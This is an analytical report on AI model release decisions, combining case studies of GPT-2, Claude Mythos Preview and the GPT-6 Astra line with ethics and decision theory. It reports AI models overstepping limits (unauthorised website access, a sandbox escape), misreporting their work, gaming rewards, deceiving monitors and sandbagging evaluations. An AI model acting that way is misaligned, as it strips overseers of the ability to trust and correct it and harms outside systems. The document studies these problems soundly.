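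Some committees also avoid combining all risks and benefits into one total. According to *Duty and healing*, the bioethicist Benjamin Freedman and his colleagues at McGill University developed an approach that weighs the risks of treatment separately from risks that serve only the research. Even if a new drug were good for a patient overall, that would not justify an extra biopsy that researchers wanted only for their data. A developer could similarly weigh the risks to users against the benefits to them, then judge separately whether the risk to third parties was acceptable.

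Third parties are more like children in medical research than like adult volunteers, because they can't consent. If a study offers a child no direct benefit, US regulations generally limit the risk to minimal or slightly above, and define minimal risk by comparison with the risks of daily life. A one-in-a-million chance of a serious loss might fall within that limit, but the journalists' 2% chance would not.

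Developers can't simply copy these committees, however, because the committees mainly protect people who take part in a study. Under US regulations, they should not count the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings. A committee reviewing an experiment with an AI model would therefore consider the risks to participants, but not the chance that someone could later use the results to harm others.

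## How developers have decided

AI developers mostly write their own release rules, unlike ethics committees, which apply rules that governments wrote. OpenAI now publishes some of its rules, though, partly to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. In each of the four cases below, we can ask whether the choice would still have been hard if the developer had known all the consequences.

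### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write convincing fake news. OpenAI withheld the full 1.5-billion-parameter version because it was worried about misuse. According to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*, some researchers thought this a wise precaution and others dismissed it as a publicity stunt. In May OpenAI began releasing larger versions in stages, and it released the full model in November.

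Researchers and programmers who wanted to study the model or build on it stood to gain from a release, while readers were at risk because others might use it to deceive them. OpenAI knew what the model could write, but not how many people would use it to deceive, how well they would succeed, or how soon someone else would build an equivalent. These are questions of fact, and a staged release could help answer them by letting OpenAI watch how people used the smaller versions first. By November the feared harms had not appeared, which The Decoder attributes partly to the arrival of alternatives. Since OpenAI released the full model once it had this evidence, it probably faced an evidence gap.

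It is less clear that releasing the model in stages was better than releasing it all at once. Chip Huyen, an engineer then at Nvidia, doubted that the stages helped much, because others could easily replicate the work, though she thought they might set a useful precedent. If she was right, researchers waited nine months for the full model and the wait protected hardly anyone. The lack of harm after November does not settle the question, because nobody knows what would have followed a full release in February.

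### Claude Mythos Preview

For the next seven years, most developers added safeguards to their models and released them. Anthropic broke with this practice in April 2026, when it limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders. Anthropic had much firmer evidence of danger than OpenAI had in 2019. Paul, Weiss' *A Model Too Powerful to Release* dates the system card, Anthropic's report on its tests of the model, to 7 April.

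Anthropic reported that the model had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD by connecting to it. The model could also turn flaws into working attacks. It produced 181 in a test on the Firefox browser, whereas Anthropic's previous model had produced two in several hundred attempts. These are the company's own results, but The Decoder also quotes Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading Linux kernel developer, who had independently noticed that AI-written security reports had suddenly become good.

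Skill at finding software flaws helps both the people who repair software and the people who attack it. Everyone whose computers ran software with unrepaired flaws was at risk. Anthropic therefore set up Project Glasswing, which let selected organisations use the model to find and repair flaws in critical software. These were eleven partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use, after which partners would pay, so it also stood to gain. It planned to test new safeguards on a less dangerous model before making models of this class widely available.

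Glasswing looks clearly better than an immediate release without those safeguards. It gave defenders a head start while few attackers had anything similar, and it delayed the benefit to other users without cancelling it. A developer could reach this conclusion without knowing exactly how to weigh benefit against harm. It is harder to say whether Anthropic should have admitted 500 organisations instead of about 50. More defenders would have found more flaws, but every extra participant would have added some risk of theft or misuse. The question is hard mainly because Anthropic lacked evidence about how fast partners could repair the flaws and how soon attackers would have a comparable model. Those two factors also determine the value of Commey's defender-first window.

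Anthropic later released a related model, Claude Fable 5.1, to the public on 1 September and reserved Mythos 5.1 for organisations it had picked, according to the blog post *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026). The post also says that the US government had cut off Fable and Mythos in June and was involved when access returned in July, so Anthropic did not make every decision about access by itself.

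### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its scope and authorisation or for telling users what work it had done (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). The people at risk were users who relied on the model's reports and outsiders whose systems it might enter without permission. OpenAI had just disclosed that some of its agents had accessed government websites without authorisation (NPR, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure*, 2026).

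Jain also described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness", or giving up when a task becomes difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models, so users would have gained a more persistent assistant. A good human assistant works hard and still asks before opening someone else's files, so usefulness and respect for other people's limits don't have to conflict, even if nobody can rank them. Further training might produce a model that does both, and then nobody would have to weigh one value against the other.

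Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. Customers could use GPT-6 Astra during the seven-week delay, so they went without only the improvements, which can be substantial. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost.

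OpenAI could also have taken a middle course, such as giving GPT-6.1 Astra to a few testers or releasing it without the tools it needs to act on other people's systems. It chose to wait because, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it needed more time to meet its safety standards. If a few more weeks of work could fix the fault, waiting was probably better than releasing the model at once or abandoning the line. To confirm this, outsiders would need to know how often the model exceeded its authority and what happened when it did. They lack that information, but there is no sign that the options were morally incomparable.

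*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the system card for the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI found that this model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of alignment (whether a model does what people intend) but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. Reporting to users was one of the two respects in which GPT-6.1 Astra had fallen short. The card compares GPT-6.2 Astra with GPT-6 Astra, so it may still report more honestly than the model OpenAI shelved. But OpenAI evidently doesn't require every release to match the last one in every respect, so its "bar" must leave room for judging which faults are tolerable.

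### The unreleased models of November 2026

On 24 November 2026, Axios cited more than two dozen unnamed sources in a report on a debate inside OpenAI and Anthropic about their unreleased models. According to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), the sources said that the models surpass every released system in mathematics, science and AI research but are harder to control, and that some may never be released to the public.

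Daily Sabah summarises the sources' two main worries. Developers train these models by rewarding them for passing tests, and a capable model can learn to get the reward by cheating or evading restrictions. The models also increasingly conceal their reasoning, and some have given human monitors deceptive explanations.

Scientists have already gained from the models. The mathematician Levent Alpöge used a research version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. The communities behind Lean, a language for checking proofs by computer, and its library Mathlib said they had verified the proof. The companies would also gain from a release, since a long delay may send customers to a rival. Some employees told Axios they feared that executives would put profit before safety. Those at risk include outside organisations that a badly controlled model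 might attack.

Some employees thought that researchers could fix the problems, others wanted to keep future models inside the companies, and others wanted to stop training new ones. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* mentions a middle option of offering the models only through business, scientific and mathematical applications. Neither company had chosen any of these options for its whole next generation. OpenAI released its GPT-6.2 models that month, but they were separate from the systems under debate.

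Nobody outside the companies can tell whether one option was plainly better. Inc. Russia points out that the models' characteristics are secret, so independent experts cannot assess the danger. The employees seem to disagree partly about whether anyone can make the models controllable, a factual question on which two people with identical values could differ. The employees might also disagree about how much risk a mathematical proof or a new medicine is worth, but their recommendations alone would not show this, just as a board's votes would not.

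More testing may not make the decision to release or withhold a model any easier if the model can hide what it is able to do. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when testers pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected. A developer's board could easily mistake the difficulty this creates for moral incomparability, when the board actually lacks a way to get the facts.

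### Keeping a model inside the company

Anthropic told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous*. The company added that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and that it had delayed an early stage of training for a recent model to improve security.

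During internal use, an earlier version of Mythos Preview escaped from a secured test environment, gained access to the internet and posted details of its method on public websites. OpenAI accepts in *Path to Astra* (2026) that a model may take unauthorised action during internal development as well as after release.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) concludes that, for some kinds of misalignment, catastrophic harm is more likely to come from use inside the company than from customers' use. Internal use is worrying partly because the model may help build its successors. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra describes how a model could alter test results or plant flaws in research software. If nobody noticed, the damage could carry over into the safety measures for later models.

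This does not make release better than withholding. Suppose the hypothetical developer uses its system internally whether it chooses R or W, and internal use causes 30 serious losses a year. R then leads to 230 losses and W to 30. The difference is still 200, so the two are as hard to rank as before. The 30 losses matter when the developer considers a further option, such as switching the system off or never training it. A company that decides only whether to release a model leaves out these options, which would reduce the risk from internal use.

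### OpenAI's risk limits

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two thresholds, High and Critical, for each of the three kinds of ability it covers: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In cybersecurity, for example, a model counts as High if it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It counts as Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many of the best-defended systems without human help.

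OpenAI has committed not to deploy a model it rates High until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. For a model it rates Critical, it must have safeguards even during development. A group of senior staff, the Safety Advisory Group, recommends which safeguards a model needs. The company's leaders can accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees them.

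In May 2026, OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its legal duties. Under it, staff estimate the risk that remains after safeguards. If that risk exceeds an acceptable level, OpenAI does not deploy the model until it has reduced the risk. In deciding what to accept, staff consider how likely and how large the harm would be and whether the safeguards are adequate, and they add a safety margin. The listed factors do not include the benefit to users.

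These rules therefore set a limit on risk that applies however large the benefits are. OpenAI may deploy a model that is under the limit without having to make the difficult judgment of whether deploying it is better than withholding it.

The *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The later document covers smaller disasters, including a single incident that kills more than 50 people or costs $1 billion. It would cover the 200 losses from the hypothetical release R if they were deaths in one cyberattack, but R would reach neither figure if 200 people separately lost their savings to fraud. OpenAI says that its safeguards also address many lesser harms, but these limits would not stop the release in the fraud case, and they do not help decide whether R is better than W.

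Even for the largest dangers, someone has to decide what is "acceptable". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the document is not much of a commitment because its sections on safeguards generally don't state how much assurance OpenAI needs. When OpenAI could not rule out that a model had crossed a threshold, it has cautiously treated the model as if it had. This caution doesn't help when people agree about the facts but disagree about how much remaining risk to accept, so the advisory group and the company's leaders then have to use their judgement.

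GPT-6 Astra was the first model OpenAI rated Critical under its safety framework. The framework's 2025 text calls for OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards for a Critical model. In August 2026 OpenAI said that Astra might reach that level. It paused some training for two weeks, continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls, and held back certain larger runs for longer. On 1 September it confirmed the rating and judged the safeguards sufficient, and it released the model two days later. In the meantime it had announced that it was rewriting the framework, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported.

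The same company sets the limit, judges whether its own product meets it, and can change it. By November OpenAI had added safety cases to its process and required a review before a model moved from research to internal use, and another before public release. These steps should make its judgements more careful but not independent.

### Anthropic's policy and the risk that rivals already pose

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* once committed the company to delaying development that might be dangerous. Version 3.0, published in February 2026, weakened that commitment. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*, Anthropic would no longer stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released a comparable or better one. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3: A Matter of Trust*, Anthropic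 reasoned that a company doesn't make the world safer by sticking to such a rule while its competitors continue development. He objects that people had relied on the earlier promises, and that breaking them makes it harder for laboratories and governments to trust each other.

Under the policy, which now centres on explanation, Anthropic publishes a report every three to six months on the dangers its models pose and what it is doing about them. It has said outside experts will review the reports. They are meant to cover both a model's absolute risk, which is all the danger it poses, and its marginal risk, which is the danger it adds to that from rivals' models. The chief executive, the board and a separate trust are among those who can veto big advances in capability. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3: Dive Into The Details* calls the policy a plan of action, not a set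 of commitments, because Anthropic can change it at any time. By August Anthropic had already updated its thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons.

On these accounts, the exception in Anthropic's policy depends on how much difference one company's restraint would make, not on whether a model's benefits outweigh its risks. A rival's release can therefore change what Anthropic will do about a model that is just as dangerous as before, unlike under a fixed risk limit such as OpenAI's.

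That is a reasonable question, but a developer has to ask it about benefits too. Suppose a rival already offers a system like R, and 190 of the 200 losses would happen even if the developer withheld its own. R then adds only ten losses, which could make release much easier to justify if R still added the same benefits. But users might save 95% of the same hours with the rival's system, in which case R adds only 2.5 million hours. That is still 250,000 hours per loss, as before, so R remains unranked with W.

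Another weakness of the exception is that two laboratories with equally dangerous models on the market can each cite the other's model as grounds for continuing, even though both might prefer that both stopped. OpenAI has a narrower exception. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, but only if the overall level of risk does not increase.

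### How tiered access can settle a hard choice

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues that developers can change the risk of disaster from AI, so they should not think of it as a throw of the dice with fixed odds. They have to ask how to build a system as well as whether to build it. The same applies to release. Tiered access, which means giving different people access to different capabilities, may keep most of a system's benefit while removing most of the harm.

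In a recent example, OpenAI gave ordinary customers a version of GPT-6 Astra with strong safeguards against misuse. It initially allowed only a small group of testers to use the model for advanced cybersecurity work, and planned to extend this access to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. The model refuses a wider range of requests from accounts that OpenAI considers risky. OpenAI tightened access again for GPT-6.2 Astra, and planned to offer the version with fewer cybersecurity refusals only to a smaller group with separate approval.

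This can change a ranking. Suppose the hypothetical developer finds that a few advanced functions account for 140 of R's 200 losses but only 2 million of the 50 million hours saved. It could withhold those functions and release the rest to the public. The table compares this option with a half-size release, which offers the whole system to half as many people. As before, any rate from 100,000 to 500,000 hours per loss is assumed to be permissible.

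| Option | Hours saved | Serious losses | Net value at 100,000 hours per loss | Net value at 500,000 hours per loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full release (R) | 50 million | 200 | +30 million | −50 million |
| Tiered access | 48 million | 60 | +42 million | +18 million |
| Half-size release | 25 million | 100 | +15 million | −25 million |
| Withholding (W) | none | none | 0 | 0 |

Tiered access is better than both R and W at every permissible rate, so the developer can choose it without ranking R against W. This is because the two parts of the system have very different ratios of benefit to harm. The advanced functions save about 14,000 hours for each loss they cause, which is too few even at the lowest rate, while the other functions save 800,000 hours per loss, which is enough even at the highest rate.

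The half-size release, also a compromise, doesn't settle the choice because it halves both the benefit and the harm. Each loss still corresponds to 250,000 hours, so the half-size release is unranked with W, just as R is. A middle option settles a hard choice only if it removes a larger share of the harm than of the benefit. A smaller release can still be useful as a trial, because the developer may learn from it.

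The 60 remaining losses still fall on people who did not agree to the risk, and the figures hold only if the restrictions work. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for an earlier model. About one attempt in twelve got past the model itself, though OpenAI has other safeguards behind it. OpenAI also warned that its checks might slow or stop legitimate users' work, including defensive security work and long tasks unrelated to hacking.

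A developer can sometimes share what a system produces without sharing the system. Anyone can read the proof of the Riemann hypothesis without access to the model that helped with it. This works better for mathematics, where others can check the result, than for a tool that people need every day.

Vetting users works best when the danger comes from them. It would not have fixed GPT-6.1 Astra's tendency to exceed its authority, which could appear even with an honest customer. The developer of such a model has to restrict what it can access. Since the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's rule has been to train its frontier models without live internet access.

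## Choosing when neither option is better

Tiered access settles a hard choice only if the developer can separate a system's most harmful functions from the rest. A developer that can't still has to release the system (R) or withhold it (W), and if the two are unranked, it can't choose the better one. Philosophers disagree about what would justify its choice. They write mostly about careers, holidays and desserts, so this report applies their views to R and W.

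### Rules for a justified choice

The strictest rule, which *Incommensurable Values* calls optimization, lets people choose an option only if it is at least as good as every other. If releasing and withholding are unranked, neither is at least as good as the other, so the developer can't justify either choice under this rule. The rule supports withholding no more than releasing, though a board might take it as a reason to withhold because withholding feels like not choosing.

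The economist Amartya Sen described a weaker rule, which lets people choose any option as long as no other available option is better. He called it maximization, a confusing name because "maximizing" usually means choosing the best. Neither releasing the system (R) nor withholding it (W) is better than the other, so the developer may choose either. If an improved release (R+) is also available, the developer may choose R+ or W, but not R, because R+ is better than R.

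Chang's own rule, comparativism, allows a choice only if the chosen option is better than the alternative, equally good or on a par with it. If none of these relations holds, the options are incomparable, and comparing them can't make either choice rational.

| Rule | If R and W are on a par | If R and W are incomparable |
|---|---|---|
| Choose an option at least as good as every other | Neither choice is justified | Neither choice is justified |
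| Choose an option that no other beats | Either choice is justified | Either choice is justified |
| Choose only where a positive relation holds | Either choice is justified | Neither choice is justified |

Joseph Raz defends the second rule. He would say that if there are good reasons for both R and W, and neither set defeats the other, reason supports whichever option the developer chooses. Chang replies in *Hard Choices* that "not worse" can mean two things. It can mean that the options were compared and neither was worse, as when they are equally good, or only that the comparison failed. The number four doesn't taste worse than an apple, but that gives no reason to choose it for lunch. Raz could answer that R and W, unlike the number four, each have reasons in their favour. This seems enough to show that neither choice would be irrational. But the developer could not use it to explain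 to the 200 people whom R would harm why it chose R over W.

Raz thinks a person's wants can fill this gap. In his view, if a pear and a banana are incomparable as desserts, wanting the pear can make choosing it rational, even though the want was not one of the reasons compared. Chang objects that if the want was relevant all along, Raz counts it twice, and if it wasn't, he is answering a different question. Her objection is stronger when a company chooses for other people. Suppose a board can't rank R and W morally and releases the system for the revenue. It has either counted the revenue twice or, like a board that chooses by legal liability, left the moral question open.

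Chang also distinguishes two kinds of arbitrary selection. People "pick" between equally good options, for instance by tossing a coin, which is rational because they have compared the options and found them equal. They "plump" for one of two incomparable options without such a conclusion to guide them, which she considers outside rational agency. In *Are hard choices cases of incomparability?*, she argues that if hard choices were between incomparable options, we would be badly mistaken about what we experience when we make them. If R and W were incomparable, a board that deliberated for weeks would still end up plumping. This result is uncomfortable, but it doesn't refute incomparability, because deliberating could still have been a sensible way to find out whether R and W had a ranking.

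Hsieh (2007) points out in *Is Incomparability a Problem for Anyone?* that accepting parity also has a drawback. If options on a par count as at least as good as each other, then R is at least as good as W, and W is at least as good as R+, but R is not at least as good as R+. "At least as good as" would therefore not be transitive. Hsieh argues that comparativists can avoid this drawback, because people can justify a choice between incomparable options on grounds that comparativists accept.

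Another approach, satisficing, lets people choose an option that is good enough even when a better one is available. Some philosophers admire people who are content with a moderate amount of something good, but such people give up only their own benefit. Contentment would hardly be a virtue in a developer that chose R when it could have had R+ with no further sacrifice, because it would be giving up a million hours of other people's time.

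### Allowed steps to a worse result

Sen's rule can allow a series of choices that leads to a worse outcome. Suppose a developer hosts R+, which saves 51 million hours a year and causes 200 serious losses. The board can't rank R+ against W, so the rule allows it to withdraw the system, and it does. When the board reconsiders a few days later, the engineers who maintained the improvement have left, so it can offer only R. It can't rank R against W either, so the rule allows it to release R, and it does. Users now save a million fewer hours a year than they did with R+, and third parties are no safer.

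The board could repeat these steps. At the exchange rates assumed earlier, any release that causes 200 losses and saves between 20 million and 100 million hours is unranked with W. If each round reduced the time saved by another million hours, the release would save only 21 million hours a year after 30 rounds, and the rule would have allowed every step.

One reply is that switching back and forth defeats the purpose of both options. *Incommensurable Values* makes this point about someone who keeps changing careers, since a career succeeds only if she stays with it. People who use an AI system also need to rely on it, and a system that is repeatedly withdrawn saves them less time. But this reply relies on the harm done by switching. A single withdrawal of a few days would do users little harm, and the board would still end up with R instead of R+.

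According to the entry, Hsieh also replies that pursuing a career may change how a person sees the alternatives. Someone who becomes a musician may come to care more about music, so the reasons for a legal career no longer apply to her in the same way. A board that withdraws a system may similarly become more cautious. But its caution does not change how much time users would save or how badly strangers would be hurt, so it is unclear why the board's caution should change what it may do to them.

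John Broome argues that the first decision already covers the second. Someone who chooses law over a good musical career has also chosen law over any worse musical career. A board that chose W over R+ has therefore also chosen W over R, and should stay with W. Broome allows people to change their minds if they repudiate the earlier decision, even if they end up worse off than they might have been. He finds it puzzling for someone to endorse both decisions at the same time.

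This suits a developer well. A board that releases R after withdrawing R+ should be able to say that the withdrawal was a mistake. If it believes this, it should look for a way to restore the improvement. But a company can replace its leaders more easily than a person can change character. If a new board reverses an old one, perhaps nobody endorsed both decisions, yet users have still lost a million hours a year. Under Broome's test, there would be nothing puzzling in anyone's thinking, but outsiders could reasonably complain about the company.

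Chang would say that the board can commit itself to W and so create a new reason to stay with it. This helps only while the commitment lasts, and she says a person can undo a commitment at any time, even a moment after making it. She contrasts commitment with what decision theorists call resolute choice, in which someone follows a plan that takes account of past choices and binds later ones. A developer that wants to avoid the sequence would do better with a resolute plan.

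Other writers try to leave the options unranked but restrict how people may choose between them. In *Pick the sugar*, Bradley examines a choice between a scuba diving holiday and a safari, and argues that someone with incomplete preferences can still choose rationally over time. He concludes that the link between preferring an option and being permitted to choose it is subtler than people usually assume. The board's lack of preference between R and W may therefore not be enough to make R permissible at every point in a sequence of choices.

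A comment on the forum post *Why Not Subagents* describes one such restriction, the Caprice Rule, for artificial agents. Suppose an agent prefers pepperoni pizza to mushroom but has no preference between anchovy and either of them. If it has mushroom and knows that it can trade mushroom for anchovy and then anchovy for pepperoni, it will make at least the first trade. It may end up with anchovy or pepperoni, but not with mushroom, because it could have had pepperoni, which it prefers. A developer could look ahead in the same way. If it offers R and can build R+ only by first taking the system down, it should do so, and may then stop at W or go on to R+. If it offers R+ and knows that only R will be available once it withdraws the system, it may keep R+ or withdraw the system and stop at W.

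This kind of rule prevents the loss without ranking R and W, but it makes a developer's history matter. Suppose two developers both have R available and nothing on the market. One withdrew R+ last week, and the other has never released anything. Only the second may release R, although the consequences from now on would be identical. The people affected could find this arbitrary. A defender could reply that the rule applies to a developer's whole plan, and that only the first developer's plan wasted something.

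### Two reviewers and a small bonus

In *Take the sugar*, Hare (2010) raises a separate puzzle about risk. He asks what people should do when they make small-improvement judgements about two items but don't know which one they will get.

Suppose the developer must let one of two outside reviewers decide whether to release its system. One would approve it and the other would reject it, and the developer thinks each is equally likely to be the one who would approve. Whatever the first reviewer decides, its report will also help the developer improve an older, harmless product and save that product's users a million hours a year. Policy X is to use the first reviewer, and policy Y is to use the second. W+ is withholding the system plus the extra million hours.

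| State, each with a 50% chance | Policy X | Policy Y |
|---|---|---|
| The first reviewer would approve | R+ | W |
| The second reviewer would approve | W+ | R |

X seems better. Both policies give an even chance of release or withholding, but X adds a million hours in either case. X's expected value is also a million hours higher at every rate from 100,000 to 500,000 hours per loss. At 100,000, X is worth 16 million hours and Y 15 million. At 500,000, X is worth −24 million and Y −25 million.

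But the developer can also compare the outcomes within each state. If the first reviewer would approve, X leads to R+ and Y leads to W, which are unranked. If the second would approve, X leads to W+ and Y leads to R, which are also unranked. The developer therefore knows that X's outcome will not be better than Y's, whichever reviewer would approve. It can reasonably ask why it should prefer X now if it would have no preference after learning which reviewer that is.

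Hare argues for taking the improved prospect, here X. Prospectism is the general view that people should choose the option with the best prospects. Doody objects in *Parity, prospects, and predominance* (2019) that prospectism sometimes requires people to choose an option that is no better than the alternatives and might be worse. Schoenfield (2014), in *Decision Making in the Face of Parity*, defends a constraint on any satisfactory decision theory and argues that every theory then available for such cases violates it.

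One argument for X compares it with a policy of using the first reviewer but throwing away its report. This policy would lead to R or W with equal chances, just as Y does, so it is exactly as good as Y. X is better than this policy in both states because it adds a million hours, so X is also better than Y. Someone who prefers the state-by-state view has to deny that two policies are equally good when they offer the same chances of the same outcomes.

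This developer also has a moral argument for X that doesn't depend on how to rank R and W. If the 200 losses would fall among the same 200 million third parties in either state, each of them faces a one-in-two-million chance of loss under both policies. Users of the main system have the same chance of getting it under both policies, and users of the older product are certain to gain under X. Nobody has worse prospects under X, so nobody could complain beforehand that the developer chose it. This is a good reason to choose X, though it won't persuade people who judge risks only by the losses that result. The earlier choice between systems A and B, one of which was secretly harmful, has the same structure, so the case for taking A's extra 1,000 hours depends on the same reasoning.

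### Whether commitment can settle the choice

Chang thinks people can do more than choose arbitrarily when options are on a par. She distinguishes "given reasons", which come from facts outside us, from "will-based reasons", which we create by committing to something. A woman whose reasons for philosophy and law are on a par may commit herself to the intellectual excitement of philosophy. This gives her a new reason, and she may then have most reason to be a philosopher. Someone else in her position could commit to financial security and have most reason to be a lawyer.

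Chang compares commitment with stipulating the meaning of a word. People who stipulate a meaning assume they can succeed, and she thinks willing something to be a reason involves the same assumption. But people can assume they will succeed at something impossible, as someone casting a spell does. The comparison supports Chang's view only if people really can create reasons, as they can give words meanings.

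If developers can create reasons by committing to something, their commitments matter only when the given reasons are on a par, so nobody can make murder right by committing to it. Likewise, if W is better than R, or if third parties have a right that rules out R, a developer can't change this by committing itself to saving people time. On Chang's account, commitment also doesn't help if R and W are incomparable and not on a par.

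Suppose, though, that R and W are on a par. One company commits itself to giving people useful tools and releases the system, and another commits itself to protecting bystanders and withholds a similar one. If Chang's view extends to companies, both may have acted for the best reasons. That extension is doubtful, because a board's nine members may each be committed to something different, and a vote of five to four doesn't obviously commit the whole company to anything.

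Even if a company can commit itself, its choice differs from Chang's usual examples, which are about a person's own life. The person who commits to the intellectual excitement of philosophy is also the one who gives up the lawyer's salary. When a developer commits to R, it creates a reason for itself, but strangers suffer the serious losses. They could accept that R and W are on a par and still ask why the developer's commitment should count for more than theirs, which might be to W.

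Chang makes a similar point about choosing for others in Cherwell's *Ruth Chang*, a February 2026 interview. She imagines parents who choose their child's career, spouse and home. Their choices may not be bad, but a child who always follows them gives up some of her agency. Chang was arguing against letting AI systems make hard choices for us, but the point also applies to companies that make hard choices for strangers.

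Withholding doesn't entirely avoid the problem, because it also decides something for users who never agreed to go without the system. Someone has to choose, and refusing to commit would not return the decision to the people it affects. Chang says people can also rationally "drift" into an option because it is safe or easy. A developer might drift into release because its rivals are releasing. This seems worse than committing, since people who suffer losses could at least expect the company to have stood for something.

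A promise may be more useful to third parties than a commitment. Chang describes commitments as internal, whereas a promise needs someone else to accept it and gives that person a reason to expect the promised act. A developer could promise to shut R down if losses exceeded 200 a year. Two hundred million people can't each accept such a promise, but a public body could accept it for them and enforce it after the board has changed. The promise would limit the harm without showing that the developer had the authority to choose R.

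### Deciding with the people affected

Chang's research group is working on a way for AI systems to pass hard choices to people. According to Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model*, most systems are built on the assumption that one option must be better than, worse than or equal to another, so they produce a ranking even when none exists. In the proposed design, a recruitment system that found two candidates on a par would flag the choice, and the hiring committee would say which values mattered most. The one-year project used simplified models. A similar system could stop a developer from mistaking a calculated score for a moral ranking of R and W, but someone would still have to make the choice, and the developer's own board may be the wrong group to do so.

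Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021), in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, argue that hard choices in AI development are political. They apply Chang's idea of parity, which she developed for a single person or authority, to groups of people with different interests and unequal power. They think developers should identify hard choices early and set up channels through which the people affected can help settle them, rather than settle them on those people's behalf.

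Following the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, Dobbe and colleagues treat dissent as information that a decision may need to change, which can keep a powerful group from imposing its view. Developers should therefore look for objections throughout a project, starting when they decide what problem the system is meant to solve. If people still disagree, Dobbe and colleagues want not designing the system to remain an option. If a board waits until the system is finished to consult outsiders, that option is gone, and internal use may already be exposing people to risk.

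Their framework draws partly on the economist Albert Hirschman's terms "exit" and "voice". People have exit if they can stop using a system without penalty, and voice if they can influence how it works. A user who dislikes R can leave, but a third party never used it, and attackers may still use it to harm her. Voice is the only one of these two protections she can have, so the case for consulting third parties is stronger than the case for consulting customers.

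A group of 250 million people can't deliberate together. Dobbe and colleagues recognise a tension between including enough people and reaching a decision that anyone can carry out. A vote would be more practical, but people who voted only in their own interest would make poor decisions. In the example with 50 million users and 200 million third parties, the third parties are four-fifths of the voters and would gain nothing from the release. They would reject it even if it caused only one loss, although release is then better than withholding at every permissible rate. If users were the majority, they might approve a release that caused 600 losses, although withholding is then better at every permissible rate.

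A smaller panel could avoid some of this. A public body might draw 100 people at random, give them the evidence, and ask them to explain their reasons to each other before deciding. About 80 would be third parties. They might accept a release that did nothing for them if they thought the rules were fair overall, or they might insist on compensation first. But the panel would depend on the developer for much of its information, and might not be able to see details that would help attackers. Dobbe and colleagues acknowledge a concern that organisations increasingly use participation for show, and they want oversight with enough power to respond to hazards. A panel that could only advise would do very little for third parties, though it would protect the developer from some criticism.

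Another objection is that deliberation may not reveal a ranking. If R and W are unranked, a well-informed panel could split evenly, and its decision wouldn't make the winning option better. This is a problem only if the panel is supposed to discover which option is better. If neither is, the remaining question is who may choose, and the people at risk have a stronger claim to take part than the company that profits. Their agreement could also matter morally, though a panel can't consent for each person who would be harmed. A release that violates people's rights is still wrong even if most of the panel votes for it.

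Keeping the option not to build could also favour one side. In the hospital case, where withholding the system leads to more serious losses than releasing it, the patients it would protect are among the people affected, and they could dissent from a decision to withhold it. Under a rule that stopped any project that someone objected to, their dissent would not count. Dobbe and colleagues don't propose such a rule, but a developer that followed their advice would still need to decide what to do if the disagreement never ends.

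### Whether reversibility favours withholding

Someone who can't rank R and W might choose W because the developer can release a withheld system later but can't recall open weights. This is a good reason to wait if the developer expects to learn something useful, such as whether its safeguards work. In the original case, however, it already knows every consequence, so it wouldn't learn any new facts about them by waiting. It might still form a better view of how to weigh time against serious losses, but if R is a hosted release, it can also act on that view after releasing, by switching the system off.

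However, both options have permanent consequences. Nobody can undo a death that R causes or give users back the time they lose under W. A three-month delay reduces the hours saved and the losses by the same proportion, as the half-size release did, so it is as hard to rank against immediate release as W is against R. A death is plausibly a graver kind of permanent loss than a wasted hour, but that is a claim about how much the two matter, which the developer could not settle. In the hospital case, delay also causes deaths, so the appeal to permanent loss supports release at least as well as it supports delay.

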